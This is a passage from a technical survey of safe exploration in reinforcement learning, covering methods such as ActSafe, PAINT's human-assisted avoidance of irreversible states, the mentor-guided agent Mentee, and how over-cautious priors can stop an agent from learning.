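where $y$ is the result of the measurement. This is ordinary information gain restricted to a single yes-or-no question. The agent looks for the pair with the largest value, where $x$ must be an option it already considers safe and $z$ can be anything.

For such an agent, reading an ordinary page of the catalogue in the test world would be worth 0 bits while it was still unsure whether the trapdoor was safe, because the page has no information about that. If the agent knew that one page held a drawing of the door's lock, it would read that page first. This bonus therefore helps the agent avoid useless facts as well as danger, but only when the agent needs to know about safety.

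The method needs a safe starting point and a safety function that a Gaussian process can describe, but it doesn't need a separate value for $L$. Bottero and colleagues prove that if the safe region stops growing and the estimates inside it stay within fixed limits, the agent's uncertainty about that region eventually falls below any chosen level. This result is weaker than Turchetta and colleagues' because it doesn't show that the agent finds everything it could safely reach.

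The method also assumes that the agent can try any safe option at any time, as an engineer can with a machine's settings. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses the same measure of information to find the best setting.

An agent that moves through the world has to predict where its actions will take it. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, train a forward model that also estimates its own reducible uncertainty, $\sigma(s,a)$. At any time, many models of the world are consistent with the data so far. The agent uses this set of plausible models $\mathcal{M}$ in two opposite ways:

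$$\text{bonus} = \max_{f\in\mathcal{M}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_t \|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\Big], \qquad \text{harm} = \max_{f\in\mathcal{M}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $c$ measures harm, such as 1 point per collision. The agent is optimistic about information and pessimistic about harm. It assumes the most learning and the most damage that any plausible model predicts.

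The agent starts with a few policies that its designers know to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or human demonstrations. It adds a new policy only if it can show that the policy's expected cost stays within a budget, based on the worst-case cost of a similar safe policy. It explores for a fixed number of episodes and then pursues the task. Curiosity is useful here because the best policy may lie outside the original safe set, and the agent can reach that policy only by reducing its uncertainty.

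As and colleagues prove that the agent stays within the budget throughout training with high probability and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, dynamics that change smoothly, and uncertainty estimates wide enough to include the true dynamics.

They also built a version for agents that see only images, using neural networks instead of Gaussian processes. They report state-of-the-art performance in difficult exploration tasks, with significantly fewer violations of the safety limits. This reduction is weaker than the theorem's guarantee, which matters if a single violation would be fatal.

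Whether a budget keeps the agent from going through the trapdoor also depends on how the designer sets the cost. If an episode lasts 50 steps, each step behind the door costs 1 point, and the budget is 5 points, a policy can spend the last five steps behind the door and stay within budget. That is harmless in training if every episode starts again outside, but a robot that never restarts would be stuck there permanently. A designer could avoid this by setting the cost of going through higher than the whole budget, provided someone knew in advance that the door was one-way.

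Work on these methods has continued. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025), for example, draws on the earlier papers by both Turchetta and Bottero.

### Penalising irreversible states and asking for help

Sometimes nobody can list the irreversible states in advance, but a person can recognise one and undo it. If a robot arm knocks a mug out of its own reach, someone can put the mug back. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, designed a method called PAINT for such cases. It works as follows:

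1. A neural network, the classifier, estimates whether the agent could still get back from its current state.
2. When the estimate falls below 50%, the agent asks a person for help. It may first take some random actions to collect more examples of being stuck.
3. The person resets the environment and labels some of the states the agent has been through as reversible or irreversible.
4. The agent trains the classifier on these labels and learns to avoid actions that lead to irreversible states.

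The person needs to label only about 10 states in a recording of 1,000 steps. Once the agent is stuck, every later state is irreversible too, so the person only has to find the moment when it got stuck. They can look at the middle of the recording, decide which half contains that moment, and repeat with that half.

The penalty replaces the agent's reward instead of being subtracted from it. In an irreversible state, the agent receives $R_{\min} - \varepsilon$ at every step, slightly less than the worst reward available elsewhere. Its total from then on is

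$$\frac{R_{\min}-\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

If we count the curiosity bonus as part of the reward that PAINT replaces, PAINT solves the trapdoor problem in principle, because the agent earns no bonus for information in a state that it knows to be irreversible. With a minimum reward of 0, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, going through the door is worth −10 points, whether the room contains 1 bit of information or a million.

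Xie and colleagues tested PAINT without a curiosity bonus on four simulated tasks, running each five times. In the maze, resets also came on a fixed schedule, so the table gives only the labels for that task.

| Task | Irreversible mistake | Labels | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Entering a trench | 3,260 | – |
| Moving a mug on a table | Dropping it out of reach | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
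| Running at a set speed | Flipping onto its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

Two earlier methods needed labels for all 200,000 steps in the maze. In the mug and peg tasks, PAINT needed roughly one reset per 25,000 steps, and requests became rarer as training went on.

The paper also proves a limit on how much reward the agent can lose if the classifier is wrong, but this limit can be too loose to be informative. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the classifier's estimates are never off by more than 0.01, the limit is at least 200 points, although no policy can earn more than 100. The experiments are therefore the main reason to trust the method.

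PAINT's weakness is that the agent has to make irreversible mistakes before it can learn to avoid them. The first time it sees the trapdoor, it may go straight through. It will learn from the mistake if someone can let it out, but not if the fall destroys it. The classifier can also miss an unfamiliar kind of irreversible state, and the agent may then stay there for a long time without asking for help.

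### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues take the risky decisions away from their agent, Mentee, by giving it a mentor who can choose actions on its behalf. The mentor might be a human or an older system that is safe but not very good at the task. Mentee normally chooses whichever action it expects to bring the most reward. When it could learn a lot, it becomes more likely to let the mentor act instead, and it learns by watching what happens.

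The chance that Mentee defers to the mentor depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's habits. It calculates this for mentoring periods of different lengths, much as Inq does for expeditions. Unlike Inq, which explores wherever it can learn the most, Mentee explores only where the mentor takes it.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's chance of deferring to the mentor tends to zero, and that in the long run Mentee earns at least as much reward as it would by always following the mentor. The first result holds because Mentee, like Inq, has only a finite amount to learn. The second holds because Mentee's predictions of what the mentor's policy would earn become accurate, so it would notice if it were doing worse. Both results require that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities Mentee considers, and that Mentee doesn't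 become ever more far-sighted.

Mentee was tested in the same kind of maze in which Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent fell into traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. It earned more reward than those three agents and more than its mentor.

This mentor knew every trap, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the mentor makes mistakes. The mentor was useful even though it had no plan for finding reward, so a mentor can help without being good at the task.

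Mentee is safe only while it explores, which it does by deferring to the mentor. The rest of the time it acts on its own beliefs, and a wrong belief can lead it into a trap that the mentor would have avoided. The second theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from the same position. If Mentee is already in a trap with no way out and no reward, the mentor couldn't do any better from there, so the guarantee still holds.

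A cautious mentor would walk past the trapdoor. The room might contain 20 bits of information, but if Mentee thinks there is only a 10% chance that the mentor will go in, the room adds only about 2 bits to what Mentee expects to learn. This figure falls further as Mentee watches the mentor stay out. But Mentee might still go in later by itself if it came to believe the room held a large reward.

Cohen and colleagues describe an agent by Kosoy that closes this gap by taking an action in a state only if the mentor has already taken that action there. This approach works only with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe, so it doesn't extend to the general environments Mentee is designed for.

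Another approach lets the agent act freely while a human blocks dangerous actions. This interferes less with the agent, but the human has to recognise the danger in time. A human may avoid some complicated and fatal sequence of actions only because it wouldn't occur to them, and may fail to recognise it when an agent tries it.

### When caution prevents learning

All these methods can stop an agent from learning that something is safe. In an extreme case, Aslanides's demonstration "Dogmatic priors", the agent stays in its corner because it begins 99% sure of traps that aren't there.

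Given that belief, staying put is reasonable. Suppose waiting costs 1 point per step, a trap costs 5 points per step forever, and the agent expects to earn 10 points per step if the next square is safe. If $q$ is the probability of a trap, moving is worth

$$-5q + 10(1-q)$$

points per step, or −4.85 when $q$ is 99%. The agent should move only if $q$ is below about 73%, but waiting in the corner will never bring it down.

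A large enough curiosity bonus would overcome this fear, but a safety restriction would still stop the agent. With an estimated 99% chance of a trap, the square would fail Moldovan and Abbeel's test at every safety level they used in their Mars experiments. An agent that assumes the worst plausible model would also avoid the square. Justified and mistaken fears would trigger the restriction alike, because both produce the same estimate of the risk.

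Less extreme versions appeared in the experiments. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's small grid worlds, the agent could go east, where the exploration bonuses were much higher. The only danger was an unseen square with five possible heights, one of which would be too high to climb on the way back. An agent that required a 100% chance of return never went east. In the experiment by Turchetta and colleagues, some of the ground near the crater was safe, but the rover didn't have enough data to prove it, so it stayed away.

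PAINT's classifier made a similar mistake in the maze. It correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible but marked everything else as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. This helped with the task because the agent wasted less time elsewhere, but it would have kept an agent meant to explore out of most of the maze.

A false belief that a square is dangerous is therefore harder to correct than a false belief that it is safe. An agent that wrongly thinks a square is safe will find out when it steps there, though the step may destroy it, while one that wrongly thinks a square is a trap never steps there and can stay wrong forever unless it gets evidence some other way. The Mars rovers could get that evidence by seeing the ground ahead or inferring its height from the ground nearby, and Mentee could get it by watching its mentor cross the square.

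Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to bringing up children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can recover from most mistakes, with a broken arm, for example, but not a broken neck. The child can then learn which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try before being left to explore alone.
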